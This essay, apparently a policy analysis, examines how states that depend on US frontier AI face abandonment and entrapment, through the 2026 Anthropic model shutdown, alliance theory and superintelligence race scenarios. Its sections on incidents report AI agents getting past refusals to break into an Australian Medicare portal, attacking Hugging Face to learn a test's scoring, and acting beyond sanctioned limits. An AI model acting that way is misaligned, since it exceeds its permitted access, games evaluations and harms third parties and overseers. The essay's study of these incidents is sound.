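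Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the evidence. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained twelve questions, including whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. None of the questions was about the order's effect on allies.

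### A kill switch or a short dispute?

Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI for the first time. A less alarming reading is that a company and its regulator disagreed about one jailbreak, and foreign users briefly lost access as a side effect.

Several facts support a less alarming reading of the shutdown. The models had been out for three days, so hardly anyone abroad could have come to depend on them. Anthropic's other models kept working, and by 1 July the European Union had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. American users lost Fable 5 as well. Axios wrote that the shutdown had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, but it gave no example.

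A dependent state has more reason to worry about how little the order required than about the damage it did in June. Lutnick needed only one confidential letter, and did not have to publish evidence or consult the allied governments whose power companies and hospitals Anthropic had just invited into Glasswing. British users got no exemption, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. A similar letter sent a year after a model's release would hit defenders who used that model every day, and Axios reported in July that Commerce still had the power to send one.

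Allies were also lucky that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The order therefore hurt American customers too, which gave the company, its customers and members of Congress a strong reason to want it lifted. If developers learn to verify nationality reliably, a future government could cut off only foreigners, and the people with the most influence in Washington would have much less reason to complain. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June came close to this, since it restored the model to approved American organisations while foreign partners waited.

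The episode is weaker evidence about what Washington would do in an emergency. Washington lifted the controls within three weeks, and nothing in the record suggests that it meant to punish allies. A government that treats allies carelessly in normal times might still protect them in a crisis, when their collapse would hurt it too. But defence ministries planning for a crisis now have a documented example of careless treatment and no promise that Washington would treat them better.

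### How allied governments reacted

The order came three days before G7 leaders gathered in Evian, France. The European Commission did not dispute that powerful models might need controls, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said such measures should not discriminate against trusted partners, according to Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the shutdown proved that technological sovereignty had never been an abstract idea. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier models critical infrastructure, though many of them avoided pointing directly at the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

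Governments privately tried to regain access. At the summit's opening dinner, diplomats discussed with Lutnick a plan to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the advanced models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that the French president also raised the matter with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The White House replied that it had an open line of communication with allies. An official from the United Arab Emirates later made a similar request, telling Axios that strategic partners should help set common standards rather than simply have controls imposed on them.

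Those making these requests all accepted that Washington would control access, and asked to be among those who received it. In late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. They evidently judged that a quarrel with Washington would do them more harm than the shutdown had.

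NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, drawing on reporting by Politico, described allies as frustrated by the sudden changes but still pressing for access to Mythos. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would attend partly to reassure them that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. But the State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, was not sending anyone. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, expected the subject to come up only outside the formal sessions, because allies avoid formally discussing matters they disagree on.

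In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), the allies say they are "adopting powerful AI models", but the text contains nothing about who may use or withdraw them. The allies may still have had concerns about this. *NATO After Ankara* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, says that one of the European allies' main unspoken aims was to avoid a public argument with the United States. An argument over AI might have put at risk American help with Ukraine and with their own defence.

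### Delay, weaker service and shortages

A supplier can also reduce protection without withdrawing anything, most simply by releasing a model to some customers before others. Under the executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government a new model up to thirty days before release, and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. When the administration finished the confidential review framework in August, it did not say when companies would begin to use it, Fortune (2026) reported. A month's delay matters little for everyday uses such as help with an essay, but it matters more to a bank if the new model can find security flaws that the old one misses, because defenders with early access can repair their systems while everyone else's remain vulnerable.

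Winter-Levy expects restrictions to become more aggressive if AI progress speeds up and the best models pull far ahead of the cheaper alternatives. Allied government agencies might then keep some access to the strongest systems while the public lost it. That would protect an ally's intelligence service but might leave its hospitals unprotected.

Weaker service is harder to notice than a full withdrawal. When Fable 5 came back, its new filter blocked more harmless coding requests than before, and blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic applied this to all users, told them when it happened and explained why. But a supplier could use the same system to treat customers differently by country, and would not have to announce it. Such filters also affect defence directly, because Fable 5's are designed to block searches for security flaws even when the purpose may be defensive.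 Organisations that want a model for this work need Mythos 5, and The Decoder reported in early July that only a group of approved American organisations had it.

A shortage of computing power could have similar effects without any government decision. OpenAI said in June that it would offer a much faster version of Sol in July, at first only to some customers while it expanded capacity. It gave no sign that it would choose them by nationality. But if capacity ran short during a wave of cyberattacks, the American government could press the company to serve domestic customers first. Something similar happened with medical masks in April 2020, when the Trump administration asked 3M to stop exporting respirators from its American factories to Canada and Latin America. The company objected publicly, and within days the two sides reached a deal that let the exports continue, but the request had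 shown Canada that the United States might put its own needs first even with a close ally.

The leading power can also withhold protection to gain leverage in a dispute unrelated to AI. In December 2025 the United States suspended its Technology Prosperity Deal with the United Kingdom, reportedly out of frustration with British positions in trade talks on issues such as food standards and the digital services tax. No British user lost access to a model as a result, and cooperation on testing continued enough for the AI Security Institute to evaluate Mythos Preview the following April. But the deal was the formal basis for joint work on AI safety, and the United States was willing to put that work on hold to win concessions on farm goods. Australia can at least try to keep trade conditions out of its own deal.

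### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep strong security software out of foreign hands. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market programs only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles that number. Netscape therefore made a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a weaker version with 40-bit keys for users abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the weaker version in eight days, using idle time on other people's computers.

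The US government then began making exceptions for users it trusted. From 1997, approved banks abroad could obtain special certificates that switched a customer's browser to strong encryption while the customer was connected to the bank. Most other foreign websites had to keep using weak encryption. Lutnick's list of approved organisations works in much the same way and leaves the same gap, because attackers can choose a target that is not on the list.

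The controls largely ended in January 2000, when the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. By then they were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone determined to get it. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. Supporters of the encryption program PGP had printed its source code in books, exported the books legally and scanned them back into computers in Europe. A panel of federal appeal judges had also ruled against the government in 1999, finding that encryption source code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

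Similar pressures now affect AI controls. Legion Legaltech's lawsuit includes the related argument that a model and its answers are information that the government may not freely restrict. European governments are talking about buying less American technology. Anthropic's tests suggest that a Chinese model could already do what had alarmed Commerce.

Encryption was much easier to copy than frontier AI models, however. A good programmer could write it from published mathematics, and an exported program kept running on the buyer's computer whatever Washington later decided. Frontier models take enormous computing power to train, and customers use the closed ones through the supplier's servers, so the supplier can cut them off at any time. Customers can run open-weight models on their own computers, but how useful these are as a fallback depends on how far they trail the best models. If they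 stay close, restrictions on American models will mostly cost American companies money, and the history of encryption suggests that such restrictions will not last. If the gap grows, foreign customers will have no good alternative, and Washington will feel much less pressure to lift the restrictions.

The weak encryption made for foreigners also outlasted the policy, as many programs supported it for years after anyone needed it. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick common browsers and websites, including one belonging to the US National Security Agency, into using it.

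## What if the danger comes from the leading power's own laboratories?

In both abandonment and entrapment, the stronger partner makes a decision that either leaves its ally without help or pulls it into a quarrel. Neither term describes a protector that stays friendly but harms its ally by accident.

Military alliances have had such accidents. In January 1966, an American bomber collided with a refuelling aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares, and four hydrogen bombs fell. None caused a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium. Such accidents were rare enough for alliance theorists to leave aside. But AI developers run their most capable models around the clock, often with internet access. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and Australia's government heard nothing about it for twelve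 weeks.

### The Medicare breach

The website belonged to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Academics used the site to look up totals, such as Medicare spending. An internal team at OpenAI had told an agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released on 23 November, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models.

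The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which refused some of its requests until it found a way around them. It got in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI later said that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file on the server, and seen aggregate health statistics. The company told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the material retrieved, which would contradict OpenAI's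 account. The portal is separate from the systems that hold individual claims, so patients were probably never at much risk.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", which seems right. The worrying part is that the agent was looking up statistics, and nobody had asked it to test anyone's security. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s AI agent couldn’t find the data it wanted*, which relays New York Times reporting, this was one of four such incidents in May and June. The others involved a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the Data USA website and a second Australian health site.

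The Australian government's first account was also too reassuring. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that in September Marles said the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites appeared to have been entirely normal. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of them, the Institute of Health and Welfare.

### Twelve weeks without a warning

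OpenAI found the intrusion in August, while checking billions of past training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had written up the incident by 12 August, but the company waited another four weeks before formally telling the Australian government. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the formal notification.

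The warning came on 10 September in an email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia noticed it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September.

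Australia was therefore responsible for nine days of confusion, and OpenAI for nearly all of the twelve weeks before that. Australian officials also had little control over how the breach would be announced. On 18 September a ministerial aide worried that OpenAI might announce it before Canberra was ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York five days later.

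Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also quotes him as saying that the intrusion was not very sophisticated and that the company should have told the people affected much sooner. He explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first and had learned that it is better to send a warning with partial information. An Anthropic executive told the same hearing that his company would notify Australia within days.

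Both companies acknowledged to the Australian parliament that it was up to them whether to tell a victim, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Neither California's reporting law nor the new channel between Washington and Beijing entitles Australia to a warning.

### What could Australia do about it?

Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences", but OpenAI has faced none so far. According to the news aggregator HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. That is a strange reason, given that the prime minister had described the break-in on television, but a prosecution would have been difficult anyway.

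Australian law prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed for Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, explained that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had the necessary intent or knowledge, which is very hard if its operators neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales thought Australia should prosecute regardless, because the company could easily have prevented the break-in. But that is an argument that the company was careless, and the offence Hattie described requires intent or knowledge.

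Australia received an apology, technical help and a senior executive to question in public. But it also has things that OpenAI wants, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the breach had increased scrutiny of data centre approvals. A smaller country without these things to offer might have received only the email.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all eighteen recommendations of a review his government ordered after the breach. He promised a regulator that could impose large penalties on AI companies, including those that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that the offence would apply if a model engaged in harmful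 conduct and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would then not have to find a guilty mind behind the agent's actions, which was Hattie's difficulty.

The published recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. The document created no new duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, and it has kept the full review secret. For now, if another agent broke into an Australian ministry, its developer could still decide when to disclose it.

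Even a good law would have limits. Australia can fine a company that does business there and can require it to report incidents quickly. But its regulator in Canberra would be checking tests that mostly take place in California, and would depend on the company to find the incidents.

### What the other incidents show about containment

OpenAI has called the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a supposedly sealed test, the most serious incident it has identified. PBS reports that the AI agents expected to find the solution to their test on Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined it, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

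The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In the Medicare case, also that summer, neither the victim nor OpenAI noticed at the time. A dependent state that counts on a developer to warn it is assuming that the developer knows what its agents are doing.

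The British AI Security Institute had similar trouble in its own cyber tests on the live internet. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions during those tests. The institute's job is to look for such dangers, and it has no product to rush to market, so commercial haste cannot be the whole explanation. Britain is also a dependent state by the definition used here. Evidently, a government can put strangers at risk even when it is testing a leading power's models for its own protection.

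Walsh's remedy was to disconnect the computer from the internet. That would be sensible for a test that does not need a connection, provided the disconnection works. OpenAI's barrier did not work, and Hugging Face was harmed as a result. Disconnection also does not help with an agent whose job is to search the web. The Medicare agent was allowed to be online, but it kept going after being refused, and no monitoring caught the break-in before August, as it should have.

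Failures were probably rare as a share of all runs. By early October, OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents. The review was unfinished, so the true number may be higher. Even one failure in ten million runs produces a hundred failures in every billion, and developers are running more and more agents.

Access controls do not address dangers that arise inside the laboratories. Washington issued its June order against Anthropic six days before the Medicare breach, but an order about who may use one company's model does not affect what another company's agents do during an internal test.

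### Why a leader may take too little care

A government that looks after its own citizens competently and wishes foreigners well can still choose less caution than the world needs, because it bears the burden of caution while other countries receive much of the benefit.

Suppose, for example, that a precaution would cost the leading power $5 billion and cut the chance of some AI disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost the world $1,000 billion, including $250 billion for the leader. The precaution is then worth 1% of $250 billion, or $2.5 billion, to the leader. That is less than it costs, so the leader declines. For the world as a whole, the precaution is worth 1% of $1,000 billion, or $10 billion, which is twice its cost.

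If the precaution cost only 2, the leader would take it out of self-interest, and the rest of the world would receive a benefit of 7.5 without paying or asking for anything. At the original price, the leader would break even if half the damage fell at home. Self-interest therefore protects other states quite well when precautions are cheap or a disaster would hit the leader hard.

A company's share of the loss is smaller still. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer 50 of the leader's 250, the precaution is worth only 0.5 to the developer, which would not buy it even at the lower price of 2 unless its government required it to. Foreigners therefore have an interest in how strictly the leader regulates its companies, even when the rules are meant only to protect the leader's own citizens.

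A month's delay may matter little in itself, but competition makes it look like a serious disadvantage to a government that thinks a rival will use the month to catch up. Nobody knows how likely the danger is, so a leading power that would rather not delay can always persuade itself that the risk is small.

### The case for trusting the leader's self-interest

Developers took some expensive precautions in 2026 that no foreign government had the power to demand. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI stopped training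 its latest models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have been its newest model. Saachi Jain, who leads its work on safety systems, told Live Science that the model did not quite meet the company's standard for staying within the scope of a task and asking permission. An agent had entered the Medicare portal because of the same fault. The decision to cancel the release benefited foreigners as much as Americans. Kwon told the Australian hearing that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to making models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage".

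The invented example may also understate the leader's share of the damage. The United States has a huge number of computers, banks and technology companies that a runaway agent could stumble into. Hugging Face is American, as were several of the other known targets. An agent searching for the answer to a test has no reason to favor foreign servers. As long as accidents strike at random, the steps a leader takes to protect itself will also protect other countries.

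This is a good argument about training and release, because a safer model is safer everywhere. One weakness is that the pauses followed break-ins, and the September pause came after agents had probed American government sites. Developers that learn from accidents will still have the first accident of each kind, and the next one may be worse than access to some health statistics. The companies can also resume when they judge themselves ready, and a dependent state has no vote on that.

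Self-interest gives a leader much less reason to warn others. Once an agent has broken into a foreign system, a prompt warning greatly helps the victim but brings the developer almost no benefit, along with bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. In the example, the leader's share of the benefit falls from a quarter to nearly zero. OpenAI's security team had already recorded the Medicare breach when the company announced its August pause, but Australia did not learn of it for another 23 days.

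There had been a similar delay earlier in 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reported that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Concern for its reputation did eventually lead OpenAI to write to more than 100 organisations, but it began the review behind those letters after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and made it public. Victims that cannot detect a break-in cannot prompt a developer to investigate in this way, which is one argument for agreements that require states and companies to notify each other of incidents.

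## Can dependence draw a state into the leader's conflicts and policies?

European governments responded to the June shutdown by moving closer to Washington. A state that fears abandonment has good reason to do this, but moving closer makes it harder to stay out of the leader's conflicts.

### The price of moving closer

Snyder described a trade-off in how firmly a state supports its ally. Backing the ally in every dispute gives it a reason to stand by the state. But the ally may then take bigger risks, when the state is already committed to supporting it. A state that keeps its distance can more easily stay out of its ally's wars, but the ally may not come to its aid when it needs help.

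Suppose a middle power can choose between loose and close ties to a leading AI power. Loose ties carry a 30 per cent risk of abandonment and a 5 per cent risk of entrapment. Close ties carry risks of 10 and 20 per cent, respectively. The state would lose 100 units if abandoned and 80 if entrapped, or 150 if entrapped when the leader's conflicts are more dangerous. The expected loss for each option is the sum of the two losses, each multiplied by its probability.

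| | Entrapment costs 80 | Entrapment costs 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose ties | 30 + 4 = 34 | 30 + 7.5 = 37.5 |
| Close ties | 10 + 16 = 26 | 10 + 30 = 40 |

Close ties are better in the milder case, and loose ties are slightly better in the more dangerous one. The better choice switches from close to loose ties when the loss from entrapment reaches about 133. No government knows its own numbers this precisely, but a state can want close ties with a cautious leader and looser ties with a reckless one, even if it needs their models equally.

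The calculation also assumes that close ties protect the state. If they reduced the risk of abandonment only from 30 to 25 per cent, the expected loss with close ties would be 41 even in the milder case, and the state would do better keeping its distance. Recent experience gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Britain's help in testing Fable 5 did not spare British users in June. South Korea has hosted American troops for decades and helped bring North Korea into negotiations in 2018, but Ko recounts that Washington then largely excluded it from the main talks.

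A leader can also gain from keeping its allies unsure. Snyder noted that a state has more bargaining power over an ally when its own commitment is weak and ambiguous. Ko describes the Trump administration demanding far more money from South Korea for the American troops stationed there. Seoul negotiated the figure down but still agreed to a significant increase, which Ko interprets as an attempt to reduce the risk of abandonment. A government unsure whether it will get the next frontier model is in a similar position when Washington asks it for a favour.

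### How often do allies entrap each other?

Political scientists disagree about how common entrapment is, partly because they define it differently. Tongfi Kim argues in *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) that entrapment is rare. According to Lind's *Article Review 52* (2016), Kim treats entrapment as one kind of entanglement, in which an ally's hawkish behaviour drags a country into war. Strong states can usually prevent this or refuse to fight.

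Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, also found little entanglement, which he defined as an alliance dragging a state into a military conflict against its national interest. Of the 188 militarised disputes that involved the United States between 1948 and 2010, he identified only 18 as possible cases, and these belonged to five episodes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, he thought the evidence was mixed, because Washington had other reasons to act or allies held it back. He also counted four cases in which alliances stopped the United States from escalating a conflict.

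Lind objects that Beckley's definition of entanglement is too narrow. If American leaders come to see preserving their alliances as a vital interest in itself, a war fought to protect their reputation among allies counts as a war in the national interest. Beckley did not count the Korean War as entanglement, although American officials argued at the time that failing to defend South Korea would damage their alliances in Europe. He also examined the five suspect episodes more closely than the other 170 disputes. Lind adds that Beckley's list of exceptions offers little reassurance because it includes Vietnam.

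Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research for RAND in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* They found that scholars had not identified any war that an ally, emboldened by an American commitment, had drawn the United States into. But concern for its reputation or for allies' interests had contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, and in two crises in the Taiwan Strait.

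All this research is mainly about whether weak allies draw the United States into their conflicts. A dependent state has the opposite worry, that a superpower able to stay out of its allies' wars can still pull them into its own. One of Beckley's findings supports this worry. He reports that American policymakers were often the main advocates of military intervention and "cajoled reluctant allies to join the fight".

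Weak allies have long feared being drawn into a stronger ally's conflicts. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) cites Kim's account of Japan in the late 1950s. Japan hosted American bases, so a war between the United States and the Soviet Union or China could have reached Japanese territory, but the security treaty gave Japan no way to influence what the United States did. When the two countries revised the treaty in 1960, the United States agreed to consult Japan before using the bases for combat elsewhere.

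Fear of entrapment is much easier to document than entrapment itself. Weak allies have often limited their part in a stronger ally's war. Peh and colleagues describe how Japan helped pay for the Gulf War of 1991 but sent no combat troops, and how Norway scaled back its role in the Libyan campaign of 2011 while remaining in the coalition. South Korea went further during three crises over North Korea's nuclear programme between 1993 and 2018. It urged Washington to show restraint through alliance channels, sought support from other countries, and offered North Korea incentives to negotiate.

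An ally could use the same methods in a dispute over AI, but they work best when the ally can choose how much to contribute. It can send money instead of soldiers, for example, but it can't move a data centre it has already built to keep it out of a war.

### Joining the leader's export controls

A defence treaty usually specifies when an ally has to fight. AI cooperation mostly rests on loose memoranda and commercial contracts, so a state can take on a series of obligations, many of them about trade, without ever deciding to join a conflict.

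AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) considers what would happen if Washington and Beijing shared their best models only with a trusted circle. Middle powers would have to choose a patron and show that they could prevent leaks by securing their data centres, guarding model weights and enforcing export controls. They would also have to be so useful that the patron would lose a lot by cutting them off.

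The United States had earlier put similar pressure on the Netherlands and Japan to help keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, and both restricted exports of it in 2023. Days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. The move looked like retaliation, though China did not present it that way.

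Whether this was entrapment depends on what the Dutch and Japanese governments would have done on their own. Both had security reasons for keeping the equipment from certain users, and a policy that serves a state's own interests isn't entrapment just because a stronger ally also wants it. The Dutch case does show that a state with leverage is more likely to be pressured. Chatham House notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. Washington would have had much less reason to press a country whose exports China could replace.

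A country that joins such controls may lose a market for years, while the leader can change what it offers in return. The Biden administration drew up a system to let a favoured group of countries import advanced AI chips in large numbers, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. A government that had tightened its own controls to qualify for that group would have had to start again under new rules.

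The pressure also depends on what the leader wants from AI. AI Frontiers points out that if a leader mainly wants to sell its models, it has little reason to limit its customers, and a middle power could then buy from both sides. The November rules on chip shipments suggest that Washington currently wants both to sell chips and to control who uses them.

### Changing domestic rules to keep access

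A leader may also ask a dependent state to change its own laws. Chatham House warns that states aligned with an AI superpower may have to adopt its standards and regulations even where these conflict with domestic preferences. For example, a government might weaken its safety testing because a foreign developer threatened to delay releasing its next model in the country.

There is no well-documented case yet of a government making this exchange for a frontier model. But the United States has used technology and trade in this way. It suspended the British technology deal and, in June 2025, broke off trade talks with Canada over a digital services tax, which Canada withdrew two days later. Canada was trying to protect its access to the American market, which is worth far more to it than any AI model today. If hospitals and banks come to depend on frontier models, the threat of losing those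 models may become just as persuasive.

A concession on safety would be particularly awkward, because the state would be giving up some protection against accidents and misuse to get models for its own defence. A small country might reasonably waive tests that the developer had already done elsewhere. Giving up incident reporting would be unwise, because Australia's experience shows how long a company can take to send a warning when no law requires one.

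### Data centres as targets

During the war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Tech Policy Press describes these as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. The data centres were American-owned but served customers from many countries, including some that took no part in the war.

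Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, and the Emirates also host American forces, so Iran had reasons to attack both countries anyway. The strikes therefore do not prove that data centres brought the war to the Gulf. But an attacker has now targeted commercial data centres, and other attackers may have a growing military reason to do the same. Tech Policy Press writes that the American military used frontier AI in this war on a scale not seen in any earlier conflict, and an enemy that cannot tell which servers the military is using may attack all of them.

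The United Arab Emirates shows why a government might still accept the risk. Chatham House calls the country an example of alignment from a position of strength, because it used its money, energy and location to become the first international partner in Stargate, an American programme of very large AI data centres. In return, it received privileged access to American AI. Hosting a large data centre makes the Emirates harder for Washington to abandon, but it also gives Washington's enemies an American target there.

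### Weapons that carry a supplier's limits

A country's armed forces may also depend on foreign technology that they can use only on the supplier's terms. When India bought Rafale fighter jets, France withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer. According to Tech Policy Press, India therefore needs French permission to fit its own weapons to the aircraft.

Companies can set limits too. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite service, had decided not to activate it in the area. Here the supplier prevented an attack, which is the opposite of entrapment in the usual sense. But a government whose weapons work fully only in operations the supplier approves of has a strong reason to choose those operations.

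The limits may also change after the purchase. In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company wanted to stop its model from being used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could challenge the designation in American courts, but a foreign army using the same model would have no comparable way to contest any change to the limits that resulted from the dispute, whether it tightened or loosened them.

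Dependence can affect what a government knows when it decides whether to support a war. During the Iran conflict, the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of the region at the White House's request, releasing them only case by case. An ally without its own satellites would have had to judge the American account of the war partly on evidence that the American government had asked a company to restrict.

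### The Vassal's Wager

The largest conflict that a dependent state could join is a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a narrower meaning than the White House gives the term. No such system exists, so all claims about the outcome of this race are arguments rather than established facts.

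If AI can do most of the work of AI research, and the best models produce the fastest improvements, the leading power would pull further ahead until it had a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Middle powers couldn't afford to compete, and none could make the leaders stop on its own. They might therefore back one leader and hope it wins, a strategy some writers call the "Vassal's Wager".

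Betting on a patron pays off only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of the AI it builds, and avoids a devastating war with its rivals along the way. Suppose a government gives each condition a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance of all three is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so a government can be fairly optimistic about each condition and still expect the bet to fail.

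Even after winning, the dependent state would have no protection against its patron. It could not resist a demand for territory or a change of government, and the patron might no longer need its market or data centres, since it could replace them. The patron might well remain friendly. If the government also gives that a 70 per cent chance, the probability of a good outcome falls to about 24 per cent.

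These odds look terrible, but a neutral state would face many of the same dangers. A superintelligence that escaped its makers would not spare countries that had stayed out of the race, and a war between nuclear powers would harm bystanders too. A government should therefore judge the risk by what aligning with the patron would change. Most middle powers could do little to help their patron win, though a country with something as important as ASML might make a difference. A grateful patron might treat them better afterwards, but gratitude is weak protection once the patron no longer needs them. Hosting the patron's data centres and joining its embargoes would also make them more exposed to attack during the race.

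The best argument for the wager is that one possible winner may be much worse than the other. A democracy that feared domination by China might sensibly help the United States even without a guarantee of good treatment. Both this argument and the odds above depend on one country winning outright. But AI progress may slow before machines can do most AI research, or the second-placed country may keep up by copying the leader's methods. In either case, a state that had backed one side would have given up its freedom of action even though neither side won.

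### Would rivals sabotage the race?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would not let one state win such a race. A superintelligence would endanger everyone if the state lost control of it and could let the state dominate everyone if it kept control, so rivals have a reason to sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks that disrupt a model's training and, if these failed, bomb data centres. Because each state knows that its rivals could do this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance.

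*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatened to give that rival dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, though keeping it stable would take care. It recommends that states communicate clearly how they would escalate, make their data centres more transparent to one another, and build them far from cities. If this deterrence worked, middle powers would benefit considerably, because neither leader could acquire the power to dominate them.

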